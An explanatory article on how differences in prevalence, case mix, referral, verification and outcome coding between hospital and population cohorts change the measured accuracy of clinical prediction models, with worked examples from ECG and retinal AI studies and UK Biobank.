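# How differences in prevalence and case mix between hospital and population cohorts distort the measured accuracy of clinical prediction models

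## Prediction models, cohorts and measures of performance

A clinical prediction model is a rule that turns a patient's data into a probability, either of having a disease now or of suffering a later event such as a stroke. The rule may be a short equation or a neural network that takes in a whole scan or heart tracing. Researchers build many of these models on hospital patients, and health services then hope to use them on people who are mostly well. A model's measured accuracy usually changes between the two groups. A flaw in the model may be responsible, but the groups also differ. Fewer people in the healthier group have the disease, their cases may be milder, and those without the disease may look less like cases.

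One example is AiTiALVSD, a commercial program from the South Korean company Medical AI that uses a standard 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG) to give a score from 0 to 100 for left ventricular systolic dysfunction, a weakness of the heart's main pumping chamber. An ultrasound scan of the heart, or echocardiogram, confirms or rules out the diagnosis. Two studies used the same version of the program without retraining it, with the same threshold (a score of 9.7) and the same definition of disease (the chamber pushes out 40% or less of its blood with each beat). *Prediction of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Lee and Jung, 2026) tested the program on 4,529 patients from a hospital emergency department. *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Electrocardiogram Screening for Asymptomatic Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Rhee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60,711 pairs of ECGs and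 echocardiograms from adults who had booked their own health check-ups.

| | Emergency patients | Health check-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 531 (11.7%) | 32 (0.05%) |
| AUC (how well the model ranks cases above non-cases) | 0.934 | 0.973 |
| Sensitivity (share of cases flagged) | 0.883 | 0.906 |
| Specificity (share of non-cases left unflagged) | 0.835 | 0.994 |
| Positive predictive value (share of flags that are right) | 0.415 | 0.077 |

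The AUC suggests that the model performs as well at the check-ups as in the emergency department, and perhaps better. However, its positive predictive value was much lower at the check-ups, where one in thirteen alarms was correct, compared with about four in ten in the emergency department. These results leave open whether the model has failed to generalise.

With only 32 cases, the check-up AUC has a 95% confidence interval of 0.912 to 0.999, so the apparent rise could be due to chance, but the gap in specificity is far too large to be. Medical AI funded the check-up study and employs nine of its twelve authors. People who pay for a check-up that includes a heart scan are not a random sample of the public. Rhee and colleagues cite community studies that found the condition in 1.2% and 2.0% of people, more than twenty times the share in their own cohort.

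### Models, settings and kinds of validation

A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a disease is present. A prognostic model estimates the probability that an event will follow within a stated time. Among the examples that Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, give are the Wells score, which doctors use when they suspect a blood clot in a leg vein or the lungs, and QRISK2, which estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Many such models have the form of a logistic regression:

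linear predictor = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …

probability = exp(linear predictor) / (1 + exp(linear predictor))

The X's are the patient's data, such as age or a blood result. Each β after the first is a predictor effect, the amount by which one of these items raises or lowers the log-odds of disease. The intercept β₀ sets the general level of risk. A neural network has no such short list of coefficients, but its last step commonly converts a score to a probability in a similar way.

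Primary care is the patient's first contact with medicine, usually a general practice. Secondary care means hospitals and specialists, whom most patients reach by referral or admission, and tertiary hospitals take the more complicated cases from other hospitals. A population-based cohort recruits from the general population, whether or not its members have sought care. Disease tends to be more common among hospital patients than in the general population. *CardioMeta* (2026), which transferred a model from a US national health survey to a set of hospital records, reports cardiovascular disease in 10.8% of the survey's development group and 35.1% of the hospital patients, and diabetes in 13.7% and 31.8%, respectively.

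Internal validation tests a model on the patient population used to develop it, either by holding back part of the data or by repeatedly resampling it. External validation uses new patients, from a later period or another place. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) stresses that an external validation applies the model exactly as its developers specified it, with no refitting. It distinguishes testing reproducibility in a similar population and setting from testing transportability in a deliberately different one, where performance is expected to change. Medical AI developed AiTiALVSD on hospital data, so the check-up study tests transportability, while the emergency study is closer to a test of reproducibility.

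Neither kind of study justifies calling a model "validated". Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time, so one good result describes a model's performance in only one setting at one time. That seems right, and it applies equally to one bad result.

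### The measures, on one example

Suppose a hospital applies a model with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 to 1,000 patients, of whom 300 have the disease. A two-by-two table sorts the patients by the model's prediction and by whether they have the disease.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 255 true positives | 70 false positives | 325 |
| Not flagged | 45 false negatives | 630 true negatives | 675 |
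| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 255 of 300, or 0.85. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 630 of 700, or 0.90. Each comes from a single column of the table, so adding more healthy people of the same kind to the cohort would not change either.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 255 of 325, or 0.78. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have it, here 630 of 675, or 0.93. Both are calculated from the rows of the table, and each row includes people with and without the disease, so they depend on how many of each are in the hospital cohort. Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is 885 of 1,000, and it also depends on this mix.

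All of these measures require a threshold probability above which the model flags a person as a case. A lower threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms. The AUC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so random guessing would give 0.5. The 300 cases and 700 non-cases form 210,000 pairs, and if the model scores the case higher in 199,500 of them, its AUC is 0.95.

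The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the predicted probabilities are right. Of 100 people with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20 should turn out to have the disease. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio. If the predicted probabilities of the 1,000 patients add up to 300, the expected number of cases is 300. The hospital observes 300, so the ratio is 1. Halving every prediction would raise the ratio to 2 and make every patient's predicted risk far too low, but the AUC would still be 0.95. Some papers, including the 2016 paper by Riley and colleagues, report the inverse ratio. The ratio can also be 1 when predicted risks are too high for some patients and too low for others, so validation studies should plot predicted against observed risk across the whole range.

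### Three questions behind one score

A change in any of these measures can bear on three separate questions:

- Is the learned relation between data and disease still right?
- Is this group of people harder or easier to rank?
- Are the predictions useful here?

A model truly generalises when the relation it learned still holds in the new population. In a regression model, this means that the predictor effects stay the same, so a given finding shifts the odds of disease by as much among people at a check-up as it did among patients on the ward. The intercept can still be wrong, which puts every patient's predicted odds off by the same factor. This makes the predictions inaccurate, but a simple adjustment can correct them.

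A model can score well without having learned a sound relation between its predictors and the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When its testers matched patients with and without fractures on traits such as age and pain, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital factors such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. Much of what the network had learned was how the hospital handled its patients, which would raise its AUC in a test at the same hospital.

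When patients resemble one another, their predicted risks bunch together and the patients are harder to rank, so the AUC tends to fall even if every predictor effect is correct. Van Calster and colleagues cite a validation of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences in the patients raised the median in new data to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from more uniform patients rather than from flaws in the models.

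The check-up cohort seems to have been easier to classify than the emergency cohort. Its members without the heart condition had a median age of 55 and a median ejection fraction of 66%, and 2% had coronary artery disease. The emergency patients without the condition had a median age of 68 and a median ejection fraction of 58%, and 43% left the department with another heart diagnosis. Such patients tend to have abnormal ECGs, which can cause false alarms. This difference in patients could explain why the program performed better at the check-up centre without being any better at reading ECGs.

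*Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a family of ECG models, which scored highest on every label in UK Biobank, a large British cohort of healthy volunteers. The paper gives good health, clean data and a narrow range of ages as likely reasons. The age explanation is doubtful as a general rule, because a narrow range should make participants harder to rank wherever age helps to predict the disease.

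Models do not always discriminate less well among hospital patients. In a study of ovarian tumours that Van Calster and colleagues describe, every model had a higher AUC at specialist oncology centres (0.90 to 0.95) than at other centres (0.85 to 0.93).

A model's usefulness depends on what happens after it flags someone. At the check-ups, the program would send 13 people for an echocardiogram to find one case. A clinic with spare capacity might accept that because an echocardiogram is harmless, but the same PPV would be much harder to defend if the follow-up were a biopsy. Net benefit measures this trade-off by weighing true positives against false positives. Low-risk predictions can also lose their usefulness in a different population. Specialists developed the Wells score for leg clots in hospital outpatients, where 3% of the patients it placed in the low-risk group had a clot. Riley and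 colleagues recounted in 2016 that the figure was 12% in primary care, too high for a doctor to send the low-risk group home.

No single number measures how well a model truly generalises, because every measure depends on the make-up of the group in which it was calculated. For example, researchers at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, trained an older ECG model on their own patients to detect a similar heart weakness. *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* (Attia, Tseng and colleagues, 2021) then tested it on 4,277 people from a random population sample in two Russian cities. Its accuracy was 85.7% in the hospital test set, according to the review *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, and 97.0% in Russia. Yet the AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.82, and at the original threshold sensitivity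 fell from 86.3% to 26.9%, which is 7 of the 26 cases. Accuracy rose only because almost nobody had the disease; a rule that flagged no one would have been 99.4% accurate.

Attia and colleagues could not determine whether the learned relation had broken down. They suspected the processing of the ECG signals or differences in how the two sites measured heart function, but their checks on both found little effect. They also noted that the Russian sample was healthier than the hospital patients. Two ECG models for much the same condition were thus moved from hospital patients to healthier people, and the AUC fell for one but held up for the other.

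### Where the concern comes from

In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein published *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* in the New England Journal of Medicine. They warned that a test can seem more accurate than it is, both at ruling a disease in and at ruling it out, unless the study includes a broad enough spectrum of patients with and without the disease. Their examples were carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for bowel cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Later studies did not support doctors' early optimism about either test.

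Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, illustrate the point with an imaginary pregnancy test. The test would perform very well in an antenatal clinic, where the women are either plainly pregnant or friends and relatives who very probably are not. It would perform worse in the wider community, where it would also be used on women in the first weeks of pregnancy. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term "spectrum effect" to the older "spectrum bias" because they regard such variation as inherent in testing different groups.

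Machine learning has renewed this concern, mostly because of where its data come from. Training a network to detect a weak heart takes many thousands of ECGs with matching echocardiograms, and hospitals have these because their doctors ordered both tests for patients. The intended use, however, is often screening. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, from January 2026, presents its software as a scalable way to find people with undiagnosed heart weakness, but its 13,960 subjects were patients at four US sites who had had both tests during ordinary care, and 7.9% of them had the condition. The AUC of 0.92 and the PPV of 30.5% therefore describe patients whose doctors had a reason to order an echocardiogram.

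Other groups do develop a model in one setting and test it in the other. *Deriving novel atrial fibrillation phenotypes using a tree-based artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography approach* developed its method on 1,163,401 ECGs from hospital patients in Boston and tested it on UK Biobank volunteers. How to interpret such results is far from settled. In *Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression*, Du, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a lung-disease model from population surveys in a hospital, where it performed worse. They called this "negative external validation" and, in the same sentence, attributed it to the spectrum of patients.

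## Establishing how each cohort was assembled

To judge an explanation like the one Du and colleagues gave, a reader needs to know how the patients came to be in the data. People enter hospital datasets and population cohorts by different routes, and each step can change the mix of people who remain.

### From symptom to hospital record

A person with a weak heart usually enters a hospital's research data after becoming breathless, seeing a doctor, being referred, having an echocardiogram, being diagnosed and having the diagnosis coded correctly in the record. People without the condition can take the same route, but a smaller share of them get through each step. The table uses invented rates to show how many of 100,000 adults would reach each step, up to the echocardiogram.

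| Stage reached (share of cases and of non-cases who get through) | Cases | Non-cases | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2.0% |
| Becomes breathless (50%, 10%) | 1,000 | 9,800 | 9.3% |
| Sees a doctor (80%, 60%) | 800 | 5,880 | 12.0% |
| Gets a hospital referral (75%, 30%) | 600 | 1,764 | 25.4% |
| Has an echocardiogram (90%, 50%) | 540 | 882 | 38.0% |

Each step multiplies the odds of disease by the share of cases who pass it divided by the share of non-cases who pass it. The four ratios are 5, 1.33, 2.5 and 1.8. Together they multiply the odds by 30, from about 0.02 in the population to 0.61 in the scanning room. A step that cases and non-cases pass at the same rate leaves prevalence unchanged, however many people it removes.

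The 540 remaining cases are not a random sample of the original 2,000. All are breathless, whereas half of the original group had no symptoms and probably had milder disease. Delay in seeking care may also make the remaining cases more severe. *Delayed attendance at routine eye examinations*, a study of people aged 60 and over in Northern Ireland, linked late attendance to a higher chance of a general practitioner referral.

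The non-cases change even more. Most of the original 98,000 were well, but the 882 who remain are all breathless, and a doctor suspected heart trouble in each. Many will have lung disease or a faulty heart valve. Wynants, Kent and colleagues (2019), in *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, call this referral bias, and point out that people without the disease may reach a specialist centre because they have many risk factors, which can distort a model developed there. Suppose cases are referred for their symptoms and non-cases for high blood pressure. High blood pressure will then look like a weaker sign of disease in the hospital than it is outside.

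Coding usually has the opposite effect and lowers the apparent prevalence. *Atrial fibrillation and retinal imaging-based oculomics* (Huemer, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of the hospital code for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that often comes and goes. Of the patients with the code, 99.1% had the condition, but the code picked up only 77.5% of those who had it. If codes caught 80% of the 540 cases in the table, the other 108 would be counted as non-cases, and the apparent prevalence would fall from 38.0% to 30.4%.

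### From invitation to volunteer

A population cohort starts with a sampling frame, the list of people its organisers can invite. UK Biobank's frame was people aged 40 to 69 on the National Health Service register who lived within about 25 miles of one of 22 assessment centres in England, Wales and Scotland. Most centres were in urban areas, which left out large parts of Great Britain (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024, *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*). The age limit matters at least as much, because many of the diseases researchers want to predict are most common after 70.

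*Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) reports that UK Biobank invited 9,238,453 people and 503,317 joined, a response rate of 5.45%. The rate was about 9% among people aged 60 or over and 3% among those aged 40 to 44. It was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived. *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank* (Batty, Gale and colleagues, 2020) compares UK Biobank with nationally representative surveys that had a mean response rate of 68%.

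Those who joined were healthier than other people of their age, a pattern known as the healthy-volunteer effect. Fry and colleagues compared the conditions that participants reported with answers to the Health Survey for England, which samples households at random. These are the percentages for men aged 45 to 54:

| Condition | UK Biobank | Health Survey for England |
|---|---|---|
| Any cardiovascular disease | 4.6 | 10.9 |
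| Abnormal heart rhythm | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Diabetes | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| High blood pressure | 21.2 | 27 |
| Heart attack | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The gap is nearly fourfold for abnormal heart rhythm but small for heart attack, which few people forget or misdescribe. Some of the difference may therefore come from how each survey asked its questions, as Fry and colleagues suggest. The questions can't explain all of it, because death records show the same pattern. At ages 70 to 74, the death rate in UK Biobank was 46.2% below the national rate in men and 55.5% below it in women.

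This effect can also arise when a model is developed outside hospital. The Cambridge Multimorbidity Score uses 37 long-term conditions to predict death, hospital admission and visits to a general practitioner (GP). Its developers used the GP records of adults aged 21 to 95. In *Implementation and external validation of the Cambridge Multimorbidity Score*, Harrison, Ip and colleagues (2024) applied it to 111,898 UK Biobank volunteers. Thirty-three of the conditions were rarer in the volunteers than in the GP patients. Chronic kidney disease, for example, affected 2.5% of the volunteers and 4.5% of the GP patients.

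Harrison and colleagues attribute this to healthy volunteers. The age limit probably also contributed, since the GP data included people in their seventies, eighties and nineties. Harrison and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with GP patients of the same ages as the volunteers. Requiring consent also excludes some groups almost entirely. Only 17 of the 111,898 had dementia, probably because people who could not give consent were ineligible.

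A cohort of volunteers drawn from the population may have a lower prevalence of disease than the population itself. If a disease affects 20% of hospital patients and 4% of the public, it might affect only 2% of volunteers. Testing the model on the volunteers would then exaggerate how much its accuracy changes outside the hospital.

Fry and colleagues accept that UK Biobank is unsuitable for estimating prevalence but argue that relations between risk factors and disease can still hold more widely. Van Alten and colleagues, who are less confident, compared participants with census records for the population that UK Biobank had invited. Participants were about 3.5 years older, yet 4.4% reported poor health, against 9.3% in the census. They also varied less in age and self-rated health. Some relations changed direction. For example, older people in the census were more likely than younger people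 to report poor health, but participants born before 1950 were slightly less likely to do so than younger participants.

Van Alten and colleagues then gave each participant a weight inversely proportional to the estimated chance that such a person would take part. This removed 87% of the bias on average in the relations they could check against the census, but reduced the effective sample to 32% of its original size. Weighting made little difference to the link between most lifestyle factors and mortality. The exception was physical activity, where the hazard ratio for people who did none, compared with the most active, rose from 1.34 to 2.03. Many predictor effects can thus be similar in volunteers and the wider population, but a researcher can't assume this for a particular predictor.

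Few AI studies use all of UK Biobank, and each subset adds another round of selection. The participants with ECGs are those who lived near an imaging centre and came back for a later visit. Eye measurements exist for 68,508 people, according to *Fundus Stretch Index*. *Health-related quality of life in the UK Biobank* reports a response rate of about 51% for a later questionnaire about pain, among people who had already volunteered for the cohort. Published figures on how representative the full cohort is don't describe any of these subsets exactly.

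### Two pairs of cohorts in current AI work

Several ECG models come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that supplied the 1.16 million ECGs mentioned earlier, and were externally tested on UK Biobank. The Boston recordings come from 189,539 patients aged over 16 whose doctors ordered an ECG in ordinary care between 2000 and 2023. An ethics board waived individual consent, so the cohort was not limited to patients who agreed to take part in research, but nearly all of them had some medical reason for an ECG. UK Biobank participants had an ECG as part of their visit. *Deriving novel atrial fibrillation phenotypes using a tree-based artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography approach* reports atrial fibrillation in 20,291 of the Boston patients (10.7%) and in 2,344 of 65,162 UK Biobank ECGs (3.6%).

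Age does not explain the difference in health between these cohorts. In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, the mean age is 64 for Boston and 65 for UK Biobank, but death followed within five years for 35% of the Boston ECGs and 0.4% of the UK Biobank ones. These percentages count ECGs with five-year follow-up, so a very ill patient with ten recordings can count ten times. *Artificial intelligence−enhanced electrocardiography for hypertension* (Sau, Barker and colleagues, 2025) counts patients instead and reports that 18.4% of those in Boston died at some point during follow-up, which still makes them a far sicker group than the UK Biobank volunteers.

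Sau and colleagues also show why length of follow-up matters. Among people without high blood pressure at the start, 33.2% of Boston outpatients and 4.3% of UK Biobank participants were later diagnosed with it, nearly an eightfold difference. But follow-up averaged 6.8 years in Boston and 4.0 in UK Biobank. Per 100 people per year, there were about 4.9 diagnoses in Boston and 1.1 in UK Biobank, a difference of about four and a half times.

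Published descriptions of the same cohort don't always agree. *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants* describes Beth Israel as a tertiary centre and uses ECGs from 2014 to 2023, while other papers call it secondary care and use ECGs from as far back as 2000. The 2025 atrial fibrillation paper gives UK Biobank's age range at enrolment as 40 to 79, but the upper limit was 69. A label such as "secondary care" is therefore a poor substitute for each study's entry criteria.

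AlzEye, the hospital cohort in the second pair, links the eye records of 353,157 patients seen at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London between 2008 and 2018 to hospital admissions across England. About half of them (186,651) had admission records, according to *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, which used AlzEye and UK Biobank to predict heart and brain disease from photographs of the retina. Huemer and colleagues used the same two cohorts to study atrial fibrillation, which affected 11.3% of their AlzEye group and 1.3% of their UK Biobank group.

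| | AlzEye, no atrial fibrillation | AlzEye, atrial fibrillation | UK Biobank, no atrial fibrillation | UK Biobank, atrial fibrillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44,916 | 5,735 | 39,013 | 526 |
| Mean age | 69.0 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 61.5 |
| High blood pressure | 81.2% | 87.9% | 23.6% | 46.8% |
| Diabetes | 51.5% | 41.7% | 4.3% | 8.9% |
| Earlier heart attack, stroke or heart failure | 10.0% | 40.6% | 1.5% | 10.5% |

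The AlzEye patients without atrial fibrillation are older than the UK Biobank participants with it, and about as likely to have had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure. A model that relies on signs of general vascular disease would therefore distinguish cases from non-cases much less accurately in AlzEye than in UK Biobank.

In UK Biobank, diabetes is twice as common among people with atrial fibrillation as among those without it, but in AlzEye it is less common among people with atrial fibrillation. This is probably because diabetes damages the retina, which brings people to an eye hospital whether or not they have a heart problem. This is collider bias, in which two factors that each make people more likely to enter a dataset become misleadingly associated within it. The 2025 atrial fibrillation paper warns of the same bias in the Boston ECGs. A model trained at the eye hospital could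 learn to treat diabetes as a sign that atrial fibrillation is less likely, which would improve its predictions there but worsen them elsewhere.

AlzEye has been paired with UK Biobank and, in *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, with a community study of 79,284 people in Shanghai. Some of the Shanghai participants were examined in a hospital but did not come as its patients, so where people are examined doesn't by itself make a cohort a hospital cohort.

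### When only some people get the confirming test

Verification bias arises when the result of the test under study, or something closely related to it, affects who gets the confirming test, and the analysis ignores this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a weak heart, and a model detects it with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Everyone the model flags gets an echocardiogram, as does a random tenth of the rest.

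| Who counts in the analysis | Cases: flagged / not | Non-cases: flagged / not | Sensitivity | Specificity | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with their true status | 80 / 20 | 90 / 810 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 10.0% |
| Only people who had the scan | 80 / 2 | 90 / 81 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 32.4% |
| Everyone, with no scan taken as no disease | 80 / 2 | 90 / 828 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 8.2% |

Counting only scanned people makes the model's sensitivity look almost perfect and its specificity very poor. Treating unscanned people as healthy raises the specificity but leaves the sensitivity overstated, because 18 missed cases are counted as correct negatives. The positive predictive value is 0.47 in all three rows because every flagged person was scanned.

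In this example, a random tenth of the unflagged people were scanned, so a researcher could recover the true figures by counting each of them ten times. Real hospitals scan unflagged patients because they have symptoms or a family history, so simple weighting would not fully correct the bias.

Most hospital studies apply the model to old records, so its score played no part in deciding who got a scan. But the doctor deciding on the scan had often seen the same ECG, and an ECG that looks abnormal to a doctor tends to get a high score from the model too. Any study that includes only patients who had both tests in ordinary care, such as the four-site US study described earlier, is open to this bias. The Korean check-up study is less exposed because people booked the heart scan as part of the check-up.

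### Codes, questionnaires and screening

Two studies can also find different amounts of disease in the same people. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 people have atrial fibrillation, 100 of them without knowing it. With invented but plausible rates, the apparent prevalence depends on how the researchers look for it:

| Source of the diagnosis | True cases found | False cases | Apparent prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
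| Hospital codes | 120 | 1 | 1.2% |
| Self-report | 170 | 40 | 2.1% |
| Hospital code or self-report | 190 | 41 | 2.3% |
| Two weeks of heart monitoring for everyone | 270 | 0 | 2.7% |

Hospital codes miss people whose condition never came up during a hospital visit. Self-report picks up some of these people, but it misses those who don't know they have the condition and wrongly includes others who misunderstood what a doctor told them. Screening finds people who are unaware of their condition. They tend to have milder or more occasional disease, so screening changes the severity of the cases as well as their number. The choice of method also affects a model's score, because if the study relies on hospital codes, correctly flagging the 180 people with the condition whom the codes miss counts as 180 false positives.

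Paired cohorts often differ in how they identify cases. Huemer and colleagues used hospital codes alone in AlzEye, but accepted either a code or the participant's own report in UK Biobank. UK Biobank still had far fewer cases, so using codes alone in both cohorts would have widened the gap. Huemer and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their controls probably had undiagnosed atrial fibrillation. Sau and colleagues likewise relied on diagnostic codes in Boston, but in UK Biobank they combined codes with self-report, GP records and causes of death.

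Even a definition that draws on many sources misses some diagnoses. GP records cover only about half of UK Biobank participants. In the linkage that *Fundus Stretch Index* describes, GP records end in 2016 or 2017, while hospital records run to 2022, so a diagnosis that a GP made in 2019 would be missing unless the person also went to hospital for it.

People who see doctors more often have more chances to receive a diagnosis. Sau and colleagues ended each Boston patient's follow-up at death or the last in-person hospital contact, so patients who kept coming back were observed for longer. Health-conscious volunteers can also get more diagnoses because they seek out tests. Of the conditions Fry and colleagues examined, only prostate cancer had a higher incidence in UK Biobank than in the general population. They suggest that the men who joined were more likely to have asked for a blood test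 for it.

### Facts to extract before comparing scores

Papers often leave out some of this information. Of 50 multicentre studies of cardiovascular prediction models that Wynants and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not describe the clinical setting or the type of centre. A reader may have to go to the cohort's own documentation, and should find the following for each cohort:

- **Entry:** the place, dates and age limits, and for a hospital, the departments and whether the patients were inpatients or outpatients.
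- **Losses:** how many people were eligible or received an invitation, how many took part, and how many remained after exclusions for missing data or poor images. Huemer and colleagues, for instance, dropped the worst 10% of retinal scans, which could remove frail patients who can't keep still.
- **Reason for the model's input:** whether a doctor ordered the ECG, scan or blood test because of a symptom, or everyone had it.
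- **Confirming test:** who had it, and whether the decision depended on the model's input or on something related to it.
- **Outcome:** the exact definition, the sources behind it, the date on which each source ends and the length of follow-up.
- **Frequency:** the number of cases and the total, in people as well as in recordings.
- **Make-up of each group:** age, sex, other illnesses and severity for cases, and the same for non-cases apart from severity. A single column for the whole cohort can hide a difference like the one in diabetes between AlzEye and UK Biobank.

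## Calculating what prevalence alone does to each measure

Once a reader knows how many cases and non-cases each cohort contains, simple arithmetic gives the scores a model would get if the cohorts differed in prevalence and nothing else. This situation is called a prevalence shift. Cases have the same distribution of data in both cohorts, and so do non-cases, but the proportions of the two groups change. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, write the condition as

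P(X | Y, cohort) = P(X | Y)

where X is a patient's data and Y is whether the patient has the disease. They think it holds in many clinical problems where the findings reflect an underlying disease, and they treat events that develop over time as a separate problem.

Hospital and population cohorts almost never meet this condition exactly, because how people enter each cohort also affects what the cases and non-cases are like. The calculation still gives a useful baseline, since any change in a measure beyond the calculated one needs an explanation other than prevalence.

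### Predictive values from Bayes' theorem

The hospital model from the first section had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, and a prevalence shift changes neither. Positive predictive value does change, and Bayes' theorem gives it as

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top line is the share of all people who are true positives, and the second term underneath adds the false positives. At a prevalence of 10%, this comes to 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.090), or 49%. Negative predictive value works the same way:

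NPV = [specificity × (1 − prevalence)] / [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

| | 30% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives per 10,000 people | 2,550 | 850 | 85 |
| False positives per 10,000 people | 700 | 900 | 990 |
| PPV | 78% | 49% | 8% |
| NPV | 93% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 0.885 | 0.895 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of a rule that flags no one | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
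| F1 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

The PPV falls mainly because there are fewer cases. Between the first column and the last, true positives fall to a thirtieth of their original number, while false positives rise by less than half.

A version with odds is quicker to use on a published paper:

odds of disease after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Here the multiplier, called the positive likelihood ratio, is 0.85 / 0.10 = 8.5. It multiplies the odds, as each step from symptom to hospital record did in the previous section. A reader can also rearrange the formula to calculate the prevalence from a paper's sensitivity, specificity and PPV, even if the paper doesn't report it.

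### Accuracy and F1 move in opposite directions

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the share of cases and non-cases:

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

As cases become rarer, accuracy moves towards the specificity. It rises in this example because specificity is higher than sensitivity, and it would fall if the values were swapped. As in the Russian ECG study, the rule that flags no one becomes more accurate than the model, narrowly at 10% prevalence and by a wide margin at 1%. Flores and colleagues say that comparing accuracy directly between samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful.

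F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

F1 ignores true negatives, so the thousands of healthy people the model correctly classifies don't count towards it, and it falls as PPV falls. For the same model at the same threshold, one research group could report slightly better performance outside the hospital (accuracy rising from 0.885 to 0.90), while another could report much worse performance (F1 falling from 0.82 to 0.14).

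### Precision-recall area and Brier score

The precision-recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity at every possible threshold. A common way to calculate the area under it, called average precision, lowers the threshold one step at a time:

precision-recall area ≈ Σ (sensitivityₖ − sensitivityₖ₋₁) × PPVₖ

A perfect model scores 1, while a model that ranks people at random gets a score equal to the prevalence, because at every threshold the people it flags include about the same share of cases as the whole group.

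The Brier score measures the predicted probabilities themselves. For N people with predicted probabilities pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ (1 for disease, 0 for none), it is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. A model that knows nothing about individuals and gives everyone the prevalence as their risk scores prevalence × (1 − prevalence). That is 0.21 at a prevalence of 30% but only 0.0099 at 1%, so ignorance looks excellent when a disease is rare. The scaled Brier score corrects for this:

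scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / [prevalence × (1 − prevalence)]

It is 0 for the uninformative model, 1 for a perfect one, and negative for a model whose probabilities are worse than predicting the prevalence for everyone.

Suppose the scores of cases and non-cases follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.90. The AUC is then 0.95.

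| | 30% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Brier score, probabilities corrected for each setting | 0.079 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| Scaled Brier score, probabilities corrected | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Brier score, hospital probabilities kept | 0.079 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| Scaled Brier score, hospital probabilities kept | 0.62 | 0.35 | −4.0 |
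| Observed-to-expected ratio, hospital probabilities kept | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.08 |

The plain Brier score improves in both versions, even when the model keeps its hospital probabilities and predicts about twelve times as many cases as there are. Only the scaled score and the observed-to-expected ratio reveal this error. But the scaled score also falls when the probabilities are right, from 0.62 to 0.25, so it can't be used to compare cohorts with different prevalences either.

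### Net benefit

Net benefit puts true and false positives on one scale by using a threshold probability t, the risk at which a doctor would be indifferent between acting and not acting:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. A threshold of 10% means accepting nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, so each false positive subtracts a ninth of what a true positive adds.

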